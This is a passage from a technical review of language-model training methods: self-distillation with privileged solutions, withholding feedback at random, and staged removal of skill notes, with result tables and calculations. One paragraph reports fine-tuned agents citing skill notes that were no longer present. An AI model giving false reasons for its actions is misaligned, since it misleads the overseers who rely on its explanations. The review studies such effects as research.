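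The drop in performance depends on how long the model may think. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the students did as well as their starting models or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, the students only matched their starting models or fell behind, because the starting models benefited from the extra tokens while the students stopped early. A developer who tested only with short limits would have recorded an improvement. Training answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, but that limit alone does not explain the drop, since the student that improved under the teacher without the solution was trained with the same limit.

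Kaur and colleagues also looked at forks, positions where even the teacher's most probable next token has a probability below 25%. Putting the solution in the prompt lowered the median share of forks in a thinking model's answers from about 8.3% to 3.5%, but the share stayed near 6% in an ordinary instruction-following model. At points where the student had reconsidered, the teacher favoured words such as "wait" when it didn't have the solution and penalised them when it did.

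### Do the missing words cause the harm?

To test this directly, Kim and colleagues penalised uncertainty words during ordinary GRPO training, with no privileged teacher. Wherever the model wrote one of the ten words, they replaced the advantage A with min(A, −0.5). In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer would normally get an advantage of +1.73, but the word "wait" in one now got −0.5. Answers became shorter and less accurate, as they had under SDPO. The decline was smaller, perhaps because a model can express doubt without any of the ten words.

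The experiment is good evidence that suppressing these words can do harm, but it is less clear how much of self-distillation's harm comes from suppressing them. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tried the reverse by removing or reducing the distillation loss wherever the student had written a word of this kind. The student's use of such words changed by about 1% or less, and accuracy did not improve. But self-distillation was already raising accuracy in their setting, so there was little damage to undo. They also kept the teacher's scores for all the other words, and those scores may discourage doubt before the student writes "wait".

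### Why chemistry improved

The same method had worked well elsewhere. In chemistry, SDPO improved scores faster than GRPO while making answers much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems the model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and a tenth of them serve as the test. A programming benchmark on which SDPO also did well uses the same 131 problems for training and testing, with extra hidden tests at the end. Kim and colleagues tested their own mathematics models on problems from different competitions.

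They checked this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, however, the smallest training sets hurt performance the most.

The number of problems therefore matters less than whether the test resembles the training. A model that has practised calculating molecular weights can follow the procedure without reconsidering its steps, but on an unfamiliar problem its first idea is often wrong, and it needs the habit of going back to revise it. The experiment within mathematics is better evidence than the comparison between chemistry and mathematics, because the two subjects also differ in other ways.

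### Agents that gained from privileged information

Penaloza and colleagues report clear gains with language-model agents. They trained on TravelPlanner, where an agent plans trips with search tools, and on the retail part of τ-Bench, where it handles customer requests. The privileged information came from successful runs by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, either as a list of the tool calls, with or without their arguments, or as a hint that the model being trained wrote from such a run.

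Their main method, π-Distill, uses one network as both teacher and student and maximises

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student.

In J_teacher, the network acts with the privileged information, and the objective is the task's reward minus β KL(π_T ‖ π_S), which is β times the average hint reliance. J_student trains the network on those same runs but without the information. In the on-policy version, the student acts, and the objective is its reward minus β KL(π_S ‖ π_T).

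The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks that Qwen3-8B completed without privileged information, averaged over three runs.

| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's runs and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation with reward | 37.5 | 27.3 |
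| π-Distill, best α | 44.1 | 31.1 |

π-Distill scored 16.6 points higher than plain reinforcement learning on TravelPlanner and 7.2 points higher on τ-Bench, so its withdrawal harm is negative on both. The model in the third row is a fairer control because it also learned from DeepSeek's runs, and π-Distill beat it by about 12 points on TravelPlanner and 2 on τ-Bench. The TravelPlanner result comes from α = 1, which trains only the teacher, so the student improved entirely through the weights they share.

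π-Distill generally did worse when the information made the teacher differ more from the student at the start. The information sometimes made the untrained teacher less successful, and in those cases π-Distill also failed with α = 0, which trains only the student. Training both roles with α = 0.5 was the most reliable choice. The on-policy version usually did best with the most detailed information, the full tool calls, but for Qwen3-8B on τ-Bench they gave the worst results. On seven search tasks outside the training domains, the on-policy version made the 4-billion-parameter model worse and the 8-billion one better.

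Two features may explain why these agents avoided the losses seen in mathematics. First, both objectives keep the task's reward, so they penalise habits that make the agent fail, even if imitating the teacher encourages them. Second, the privileged information includes the look-ups that the student will need, such as finding a customer's number from an email address. DeepSeek had no access to the answers in advance, so it had to look things up, unlike the expert at the two doors. Penaloza and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

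### What the solution adds

A student that improves after self-distillation may not have learned from the solution shown to its teacher. In several published set-ups, thinking is turned on for the teacher but not for the student, so the teacher would have an advantage even without the solution. Starting in August 2026, a series of audits tried to separate the effect of the solution from the effect of thinking by changing only the teacher's prompt.

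In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained students with thinking off under teachers with thinking on. After 100 updates, students whose teachers had only the problem scored higher than those whose teachers also had the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. Only the 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. They call the effect reasoning arbitrage, because the student, with thinking off, gains some of the skill that the same model already has with thinking on.

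In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) also tried using solutions to the wrong problem as privileged information. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent for Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The two columns use different benchmarks.

| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
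|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Off | Correct | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Off | From another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| On | Correct | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| On | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Showing the teacher the correct solution gave no overall advantage in any of these pairs. It helped smaller models on competition mathematics when the teacher's thinking mode was on, though at 1.7 billion parameters it lowered all three science scores. Each condition had a single training run.

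Shrestha and Tessier also split the difference between teacher and student into two parts. If T, N and S are the next-token probabilities of the teacher with the solution, the teacher without it and the student, then

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

For a token with S = 0.1, N = 0.2 and T = 0.4, each part is log 2. At the start of training with a thinking teacher, the first part, which comes from the solution, made up 46% of the difference on mathematics and 39% on science, by the paper's measure. So the solution changed the teacher's predictions considerably but did not make the 8-billion-parameter student better.

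Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, found the same benefit from unrelated solutions. With thinking off for both teacher and student, Qwen3-8B averaged 20.4% on three competition benchmarks before training, 31.1% after training with the correct solutions and 41.4% after training with solutions to other problems. The teacher's prompt described the unrelated example as neither a solution nor a hint. Replacing the mathematical examples with physics ones reduced accuracy and made many answers repeat endlessly, so the benefit depends on the choice of example.

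In one of their controls, the teacher's prompt contained only the problem, and the 4-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. This is puzzling because a teacher and student with the same weights, mode and prompt make the same predictions and, as Qiu and Agarwal point out, no update occurs. Something in the prompt wording or the computation of the loss must have caused the drop, and it may have affected the other scores too. Qiu and Agarwal found no lasting gain when thinking was off for both teacher and student. Their runs were shorter than Shrestha and Tessier's and had a lower token limit, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

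Zhang and colleagues held the answer fixed and varied how much reasoning came with it. They wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a complete train of thought of about 4,900 tokens. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with thinking off and was tested with thinking on, while its teacher had thinking on. The student gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no reference and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution, the best of the six versions. The 1.3-point difference is not statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. Replacing the right solutions with solutions to other problems lowered the score by about 2 points, so the content of the reference did matter here.

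Switching the student's training answers to thinking mode, with the same teacher and references, turned the gains into declines. The same happened with SmolLM3, a model from a different family, and the result agrees with those of Kaur and colleagues. The switch also made the answers much longer, while the training loss still covered only their first 1,024 tokens.

Qiu and Agarwal tested the teacher's abilities one at a time to find out why it teaches so little even when it has the solution. On 35 problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times each, the teacher succeeded in 59% of attempts with the solution and in none without it. When asked to continue a student's work that contained an error, it recovered in 88.5% of attempts with the solution and 63% without it. But when asked whether an unfinished answer was correct so far, teachers of all three sizes flagged at most about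 a quarter of the answers that contained an error, even with the solution. A teacher can evidently reach the right answer by following the solution, without noticing where the student went wrong.

### Teachers that see less

If a full solution makes the teacher too confident, showing it less might work better. Kaur and colleagues found that giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage at high token limits than giving it the whole solution.

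Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared showing the teacher the full solution with showing it the final answer alone or one of three short descriptions: a named strategy, a general framing of the problem, or the problem's category. The best short description beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.6 at 8 billion, while the full solution was slightly ahead at 1.7 billion. Averaged over three training seeds, the category alone beat the full solution by 1.0 points at 4 billion and 0.5 at 8 billion, although it averages 18 tokens and gives little information about how to solve the problem. Tian and colleagues did not train a student under a teacher with no added context, so the short descriptions may have helped mainly by leaving the solution out.

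Another remedy, Purified OPSD (Shen and colleagues, 2026), still gives the teacher the solution but discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from it, and ties the target to the model's predictions without the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested this method with thinking on for both teacher and student. After 100 updates, the three Qwen3 models scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores, compared with 1.9 to 3.6 points below after standard self-distillation. A teacher without the solution produces no update in this setting, so the gain is evidence that students can learn something from solutions.

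Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, replace the outside solution with one of the student's own. From a group of GRPO attempts, they put the shortest correct one in the teacher's prompt and have the teacher score the opening of the longest wrong one. They add this loss to the GRPO loss with a weight proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct attempts, so the weight is largest when half the attempts are correct. At 8 billion parameters, the method averaged 65.6% on three competition benchmarks, compared with 64.0% for GRPO and 64.8% for self-distillation from reference solutions. Reference solutions worked better overall for the smaller models, whose own correct attempts may be less reliable guides. When every attempt fails, there is no correct attempt to show the teacher and the weight is zero, so the added loss has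 no effect on the problems where an outside solution would be most useful.

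## Withholding feedback at random during training

Changing what a teacher sees does not help a model that reads the feedback in its own prompt. The most direct remedy for such a model is practice without the feedback. In a random fraction q of training episodes, the trainer leaves it out, so training maximises

(1 − q) · J_aided(π) + q · J_unaided(π).

Training withholds feedback from each episode with probability q. Setting q = 0 gives ordinary training with in-context feedback, and setting q = 1 removes that feedback entirely. The verifier still scores the answers in every episode, but when feedback is withheld, the results don't appear in the model's context.

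### What the trainer has to hide

To withhold feedback, a trainer must remove every sign of whether the answer was correct, not only the verdict. An error message reveals that the last answer was wrong, and so does a request for another attempt if episodes end at the first correct answer. In the earlier tests with irrelevant or blank messages, the stopping rule still revealed the verdict. A trainer can prevent this by ending each episode without feedback after one answer, or by asking for the same number of answers every time, with the same neutral message in between, and scoring the last one. The trainer must also choose these episodes independently of the problem. If the trainer withholds checks mostly on easy problems, the model can infer from the problem whether a check is coming.

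Written solutions can also contain traces of the missing help. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, collected successful runs from two Qwen3.5 models that had skill notes in their prompts, then fine-tuned each model on its own runs. Deleting the notes from the fine-tuning prompts, rather than keeping them, raised success without notes by 3.8 to 8.0 points in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

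However, the runs contained sentences such as "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." After fine-tuning without the notes, the models referred to absent notes in 12% to 46% of test runs. When a model was told not to mention the notes as it wrote its runs, the problem got worse, partly because the model then mentioned the instruction. Excluding the sentences that mentioned the notes from the training loss removed 72.5% to 94.6% of the references at test time and preserved task success. The references therefore give a false reason for the agent's actions, but they do not seem to make it fail.

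### How often to withhold

Take the earlier choice between eight quick guesses, which succeed 83% of the time with checks and 20% without, and one careful answer, which succeeds 60% of the time either way. If the model cannot tell beforehand whether checks will come, guessing earns 0.83(1 − q) + 0.20q on average and reasoning earns 0.60. The two are equal when

q = (0.83 − 0.60) / [(0.83 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.20)] ≈ 0.37.

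The numerator is what guessing gains when checks come, and 0.60 − 0.20 is what it loses when they don't.

Below this threshold, withholding gives no protection. At q = 0.3, guessing still earns 0.64, which is more than reasoning earns. A policy that mixes the two earns something in between, so training pushes the model to guess every time, and its unaided accuracy is 20%.

The threshold rises to 53% if each guess is right 30% of the time instead of 20%, so a single q may be high enough for some problems and too low for others. Rewarding later successes less lowers the threshold. If guesses are right 20% of the time and each further attempt multiplies the reward by 0.9, guessing with checks earns 0.66 on average and the threshold falls to 14%.

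The calculation assumes that the first answer is final when feedback is withheld. If the model is allowed to continue, it can guess first and start reasoning only if no verdict arrives.

### When the model knows whether checks will come

A trainer can instead tell the model whether it will get checks, for example with a line in the prompt saying that no checker is available. The model can then learn both habits, guessing when it will get checks and reasoning when it won't. It scores 83% with checks and 60% without, so the feedback gap is 23 points and the withdrawal harm is zero. The best policy is the same for every q strictly between 0 and 1, and q affects only how quickly each habit develops.

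Telling the model in training when feedback will be withheld suits a coding agent whose prompt lists its tools, because the agent will also know in use whether it can run tests. The list has to be accurate, though, because if it includes a checker that never responds, the agent will give the user a guess it expected to check.

Unannounced withholding suits an assistant that cannot detect whether its user will check the answer. But users who do check get correct answers 60% of the time instead of 83%. If only one user in ten lacks a checker, guessing would be right for 77% of users on average. A trainer who still sets q above 37% helps that tenth but makes answers less accurate for everyone else.

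Trainers can withhold feedback without the model knowing beforehand only if the feedback comes after the answer. If the feedback is a hint in the prompt, the model can see when it is missing. Withholding hints can still help, because it gives the model practice on prompts like those users will send.

### Hidden inputs in driving and navigation

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a driving network that learns from recordings of expert drivers and receives the car's recent motion as an input. Such a network may learn that it should stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. In the recordings, the driver has already begun to brake, but in use the recent motion comes from the network's own driving, so it would never start to brake. The developers therefore hid the past motion at random in half of the training examples. The final model behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes, both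 with and without their stop signs. All the models they compared were trained this way, so how much the hiding contributed is unknown.

Other driving studies support the diagnosis. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), models that received past motion scored better on recorded drives but drove worse in simulation than models that saw only the current state. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) hid past motion half the time in training and always in use, and its model outperformed a model given the full history on every metric. Since the two models also had different inputs at test time, the random hiding may not explain all of the improvement.

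In *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning*, Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal in a grid of three rooms. Each agent saw a 5-by-5 patch around itself, and some also had the full map during training. For those agents, the map determined how much random noise multiplied the features they extracted from their own view. This differs from hiding the map itself at random. In use, the agents had no map, and no noise was applied.

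Over five runs, this agent did better than one that never had the map, one that imitated a teacher with the map and one that learned to reconstruct the map. It was the only agent without a map after training that consistently reached the goal from every starting position. A cruder version that increased the noise on a fixed schedule did poorly, so other forms of dropout may not work. But the experiment used only one small grid world, and the successful method was sensitive to the strength of the noise when the map was the privileged information.

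### Does the flaw in scheduled sampling carry over?

Scheduled sampling, a method from Bengio and colleagues, randomly replaces true tokens with the model's own. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) identifies a flaw in this method. Suppose half of all texts are "red apple" and half are "green pear". If "red" in "red apple" is replaced with the model's own sample, "green", the target for the next word is still "apple". A replaced first word carries no information about the second, so training on it teaches the model to ignore the previous word.

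Let ε be the probability of keeping the true first word. If the model already produces each first word as often as it occurs in the data, its best prediction after a first word z is

Q(x₂|z) = εP(x₂|z) + (1 − ε)P(x₂),

where P is the true distribution and x₂ is the second word. With ε = 0.5, the model follows "red" with "pear" a quarter of the time, however much data it has. As ε falls to zero, it ignores the first word completely. Huszár speculates that the method did well at captioning because its users stopped training before it converged. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) raises a related problem for language models, whose own text can drift so far from the reference that training slows down.

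Random withholding in reinforcement learning does not create an imitation gap. The reward in a withheld episode depends on what the model did with the input it had, so the policy that maximizes J_unaided is the right one for prompts without feedback. The gap does return when a model is fine-tuned on solutions written with a hint that the trainer later deleted.

### Training with and without help in the same update

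Recent methods for language models combine aided and unaided rollouts in a single update, so the trainer has to decide how to compare them. If three of four rollouts with skill notes succeed and one of four without them succeeds, GRPO over all eight gives every success the same advantage, +1. This favours the aided rollouts, as Zhang and colleagues found with hints in ADHint.

*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding a second term to the advantage. The term compares each rollout only with others in the same condition, then adds a bonus for working without notes and subtracts the same amount for working with them. The bonus is roughly the difference between the two success rates, here 0.5, so it disappears once the notes stop helping. The whole term has a weight of 0.4. In the example, a success without notes gets about +1.89 and a success with notes gets +1.03.

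Lin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 74.0% of WebShop tasks without notes. *SKILL0* (2026), which removes the notes in stages, reached 85.9% and 70.9%. The gains of 5.5% and 4.4% that Lin and colleagues report are relative increases, equal to 4.7 and 3.1 percentage points. On ALFWorld, success fell to 87.3% when each update used only one condition, with notes or without, and to 88.4% when both conditions shared one average. SkillC normally adjusts the share of rollouts that get notes during training. A version that kept this share at half, the closest to a fixed q of 0.5, scored 89.8%.

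The improvement over SKILL0 was uneven. Success rose from 55.5% to 88.9% on tasks with two objects but fell from 100% to 88.5% on the simplest tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that when a model already does well, the difference between conditions is too weak a signal, so the method can retire notes too early.

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called DITTO to imitate people in ten kinds of task, such as haggling over a price. The model writes a draft, a judge scores and criticises it, and the model revises it with the criticism in its prompt. One term of the update puts drafts and revisions in a single GRPO group and treats both as answers to the plain prompt, so the model learns to write the better revisions without reading any criticism. A second term trains the revisions as a separate group.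 Without this term, performance on a test of social skill improved early and then levelled off.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds criticism only when every unaided answer to a mathematics problem has failed. The prompt has a fixed slot for feedback, which stays empty on the first attempt and when the trained model is in use. The model does not train on the words in the slot, so it does not learn to write its own criticism there.

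The table compares these methods with GRPO without feedback. All scores are percentages measured without help at test time, and the harm is in percentage points.

| Method and test | GRPO | Trained with and without help | Withdrawal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillC, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.6 | −13.0 |
| SkillC, WebShop | 66.1 | 74.0 | −7.9 |
| DITTO, ten simulation tasks | 67.8 | 72.6 | −4.8 |
| MulFeRL, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 46.3 | −6.7 |
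| MulFeRL, Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 68.4 | −7.1 |

Every harm is negative, so none of these methods left the model worse off for having trained with help. The size of the benefit is less certain, partly because the control's score varies between studies. The GRPO control of Shi and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, scored 6 to 9 points lower on ALFWorld and WebShop than the control in the table. GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method that uses no notes, scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, slightly above SkillC, and 72.8% on WebShop. DITTO's scores come from about 100 examples per task, and for most of the judged tasks the same model provided both the training feedback and the test scores. MulFeRL drew many more samples than GRPO on hard problems.

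### Few direct tests

None of these three methods tests the threshold calculation, because the prompt always shows whether the model has help. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that hides a verifier's output from a language model in a random share of episodes, varies that share, and compares unaided accuracy with that of matched models trained at q = 0 and q = 1.

The closest experiment withheld images rather than feedback. In *Reframe*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can crop them. Such models often request a crop and then ignore it, so they randomly assigned half the rollouts to lose the original image after the first successful crop, which forced the model to answer from what it had cropped. They compared rollouts only with others that had the same assignment. They grouped rollouts by assignment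 rather than by whether the image was actually removed because a model that never crops keeps its image, so grouping by removal would let the model's own choices determine its comparison group.

With tools, the model averaged 67.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% after ordinary GRPO. Without tools, the scores were 64.1% and 63.9%. The model came to rely more on its tools and was no worse without them. However, the new training also rewarded accurate crops, and Yuan and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. The experiment suggests that when one source of information disappears at random, a model learns to use whatever remains. A trainer who hides verdicts but leaves hints in the prompt might therefore get a model that depends more on the hints.

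### Costs

Withholding feedback uses up episodes on problems that the model can rarely solve alone. The earlier hint raises success from 1% to 30%, and the share of groups with both right and wrong answers from 8% to 94%. Withholding it from half of the groups cuts that share to 51%. Of these mixed groups, 92% have the hint, so at a nominal q of 0.5, far less than half of the learning happens on the unaided prompt. Splitting each group into four hinted and four unhinted rollouts and comparing rollouts only within each set is worse still, because only about 40% of rollouts are then in a set with both outcomes.

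Self-hinting and MulFeRL reduce this waste by adding help only after a complete failure, but they need extra samples. SkillC's training steps took 26% longer than GRPO's early on and 21% longer later. Where success is more common, the delay in learning may be temporary. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) found that randomly masking inputs in six simulated navigation and driving tasks slowed early training but led to similar or slightly better final scores.

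A model that seldom sees feedback during training may also make poor use of it. Liu and colleagues' control model, which was trained on single attempts, kept repeating its wrong answers. But *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) found no such problem with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A model trained on single attempts did about as well over eight turns as one trained with feedback, and did better on a single turn.

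MulFeRL avoided the problem even though its model always starts without feedback. When Li and colleagues gave the model criticism at test time on a set of theorem-based questions, it improved with more turns and outperformed the other methods at every number of turns.

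## Withdrawing hints and skills in stages

Random withholding uses up episodes on problems the model cannot yet solve alone. A trainer can instead give help early in training and withdraw it as the model improves, so the last episodes resemble real use. The withholding rate q rises during training, often to 1. The trainer has to decide what to remove, when, and what evidence would show the model is ready.

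Once all the help is gone, training maximises J_unaided directly, so it should correct any dependence the model has picked up. This works only if unaided attempts sometimes succeed. The imitator's search for the code in the four-door task of Weihs and colleagues does not meet that condition. Whole groups of attempts fail if help ends too early, and little time remains for unaided practice if it ends too late.

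### Testing each skill file

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, withdraw an agent's skill notes in three stages. For the household tasks of ALFWorld the notes come in six files, such as one on heating objects and one on cleaning them. Before training, Lu and colleagues set aside validation tasks for each file. Every ten training steps, the algorithm runs file k's tasks twice and computes

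Δ_k = accuracy with notes − accuracy without notes.

It drops every file whose Δ_k is zero or negative, ranks the rest by Δ_k and keeps as many as the budget allows. With N files and S stages, the budget in stage s is

M_s = N(S − s)/(S − 1), rounded up,

which gives 6, 3 and 0 files in the three stages. A file can therefore go early because it no longer helps, but the budget will eventually remove it even if it does. In a run of 180 steps, the last 60 have no notes.

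The printed algorithm compares success with all the active files to success with none, so it can credit one file with help that comes from another. Suppose heating tasks succeed 80% of the time with all the files, 50% with none, and still 80% when only the heating file is missing, because a general file gives the same advice. The algorithm gives the heating file a Δ of 30 points, although that file adds nothing to the others.

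Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, remove one skill at a time and measure the change. The heating file would score zero on this test. The test has the opposite weakness, because if two files contain the same advice, removing either one changes nothing and both look useless. Shen and colleagues therefore measure again after each removal, before considering the next skill. They also average successive measurements and retire a skill only after the agent has used it often enough and its score has stayed low for several tests.

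Sampling error also affects the test. If 1,000 validation tasks are split evenly among six files, with one attempt per task in each condition, the standard error of Δ_k can reach about 5.5 points, and a useless file would pass about half the time.

A low Δ_k can also mean either that the model has not yet learned to use the notes or that it no longer needs them. Lu and colleagues found that the benefit of the notes rose during training and then fell for these reasons. Discarding a file after a single early test could therefore remove one that would have become useful.

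### Budgets that fall and budgets that stay

Lu and colleagues tried other schedules with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows ALFWorld success rates in percent, except for the last two columns, which are in percentage points. The control is the same method with no notes at any stage.

| Files allowed in each stage | With notes | Without notes | Feedback gap | Withdrawal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
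| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 | −1.6 | −9.0 |
| 6, 3, 0, keeping unhelpful files | 81.6 | 78.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 6, 3, 0, choosing files at random | 76.6 | 62.9 | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | −0.8 | 7.8 |
| 0, 0, 0 (control) | – | 78.9 | – | – |

The model that could keep all six files throughout depended most clearly on its notes. It beat the control by 7 points with them and trailed it by 6.3 points without them. Its success on heating tasks dropped from 95.2% to 25.8%, much as SkillRL's small agent failed at particular procedures when it lost its notes.

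The five-stage schedule also did worse than the control. Dependence cannot be the reason, because the model had learned less and scored just as badly with its notes as without them. This result fits poorly with Lu and colleagues' own argument that removing fewer files at a time keeps training stable.

Choosing files at random did the most harm. If that run otherwise followed the same budget, it also ended with a stage without notes, which did not undo the model's dependence on them. In that case, removing all the notes by the end of training is not enough to prevent dependence.

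These are single scores, so some of the differences may be chance. Unaided success was 87.5% when the files were tested every 5 steps, 87.9% when they were tested every 10, and 78.1% when they were tested every 20. The drop at 20 steps could be due to stale evidence or to variation between runs.

### Revising notes before removing them

PATS, the method of Shi and colleagues, starts with no notes and adjusts them based on the recent success rate for each type of task. This rate is a moving average that gives the newest result a weight of 0.1. When it is below 0.30, a separate language model adds notes. Between 0.30 and 0.85, the model mainly rewrites existing notes, and from 0.85 it deletes or merges them. PATS also deletes notes to stay within a limit of 30 notes and 2,000 tokens.

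The editing model works from summaries of successful and failed attempts, and a program rejects any new note supported by fewer than two summaries. At step 1 of one run, all eight attempts at a heating task failed, so the editor added a note to heat the object before placing it. At step 48, all eight attempts in another group succeeded, but the moving average was only 0.43, so the editor revised the notes. By step 125, the average had reached 0.85, and the editor deleted a note.

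PATS measures the success rate in this rule with the notes in the prompt, and never checks whether the model could manage without them. A model that depended completely on its notes could therefore also pass 0.85, and PATS would start removing them. The model's success rate would then fall, and PATS would go back to revising or adding notes.

On ALFWorld, the finished models did about as well without their notes as with them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 80.7% of tasks without notes and 79.0% with them, and the 7-billion-parameter model completed 89.3% and 90.0%. The small model still had seven notes when ALFWorld training ended, so PATS achieved this result without removing every note during training. On WebShop, removing the notes lowered the small model's success rate by 3.1 points, from 59.5% to 56.3%, but its scores without notes had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across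 three runs.

Some of the small model's advantage comes from supervised training on demonstrations. Its withdrawal harm on ALFWorld is −7.1 points compared with the control that had the same supervised training but no notes, which scored 73.6%.

Revising the notes seems to matter more than when they are removed. When PATS could only add or delete notes, the small model's unaided success on ALFWorld fell by 12.6 points to 68.1%, below the control without notes. The standard deviation was 6.5 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. For the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the same restriction lowered success by 5.3 points, and freezing the notes after step 50 lowered it by 7.8.

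Shi and colleagues also found that the notes that help most immediately may not be the best for training. A fixed library of 55 notes immediately raised success at all five checkpoints they tested. But a model that started training with that library finished with 70.2% unaided success, compared with 80.7% for one that started with no notes. One task, cleaning a potato and putting it in the refrigerator, suggests why. The model succeeded in seven of eight attempts with the library and four of eight with the notes PATS had written. GRPO has more to compare when successes and failures are more evenly split. The run that started with the library also had a higher cap of 80 notes, so the starting notes were not the only difference.

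### Measuring what the model has absorbed

Success rates show whether a model still needs its notes, but a likelihood measure can register smaller changes. Shi and colleagues use the per-token hint reliance described earlier, which fell by 38% in their small experiment. It can be written as

gap = L(without notes) − L(with notes),

where L is the average negative log-probability per token on a fixed set of successful solutions.

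The gap can shrink because the model has become more likely to respond this way without notes, or only because it uses its notes less. Suppose L is 0.70 without notes and 0.50 with them, a gap of 0.20. Training could shrink the gap to 0.12 by lowering L without notes to 0.62, or by raising L with notes to 0.58.

After training, L without notes was 0.601 for the model that had trained with notes and 0.636 for the control, so the model trained with notes assigned each token about 3.5% more probability on average. It had evidently absorbed some of what the notes provided, but not all of it, because giving the notes back raised its success rate from 23.0% to 34.4%.

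The main limitation is that the solutions cover only two household scenarios, or gamefiles. A model that had learned little beyond those two could do well on this measure. The notes also stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment tests training with notes rather than the adjustments that PATS makes.

### Conflicting results for SKILL0

Lu and colleagues report that SKILL0 beats AgentOCR, a reinforcement learning method that presents the agent's history in the same way but has no skill notes, at both model sizes they tried. When Shi and colleagues ran SKILL0, it beat GRPO with the larger model and lost to it with the smaller one. The scores are percentages measured without notes, and the harm is in percentage points.

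| Study | Model size | Benchmark | Control | SKILL0 | Withdrawal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 3B | ALFWorld | 78.2 | 87.9 | −9.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | 7B | ALFWorld | 81.2 | 89.8 | −8.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | 3B | WebShop | 56.3 | 66.4 | −10.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | 7B | WebShop | 59.3 | 74.2 | −14.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 67.9 | 57.6 | 10.2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 7B | ALFWorld | 71.7 | 78.1 | −6.4 |
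| Shi and colleagues | 1.5B | WebShop | 52.8 | 30.8 | 22.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 7B | WebShop | 57.6 | 63.3 | −5.7 |

The two studies agree on at least the direction of the effect in 7-billion-parameter models. Their smaller models differ by a factor of two in size. Lu and colleagues used models that process images, turned the notes and the agent's history into a picture, and rewarded the model for compressing it, while the models in the rerun read only text. Lu and colleagues trained for up to 180 steps and tested on 128 WebShop tasks. Shi and colleagues trained for 150 steps, tested on 500 WebShop tasks and 140 ALFWorld tasks, and averaged three runs.

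A likely explanation is that the smallest model could not use the notes at first. PATS begins with supervised training that teaches the model to read its notes. Without this stage, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% on ALFWorld, below both SKILL0 and GRPO. SKILL0 doesn't have this stage, so a weak model may spend the first two-thirds of training with a longer prompt that it cannot use. Running SKILL0 with the same supervised stage would test this explanation.

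Even at 7 billion parameters, the absolute scores are hard to compare. SKILL0's success rate on ALFWorld was 89.8% in its own paper, 85.9% in the SkillC comparison and 78.1% in the rerun. Its average on seven sets of search questions was 44.4% in its own paper and 41.7% in the rerun. That difference comes entirely from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, on which it scored 66.9% and 37.6%, respectively.

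### Fixed schedules and measured ones

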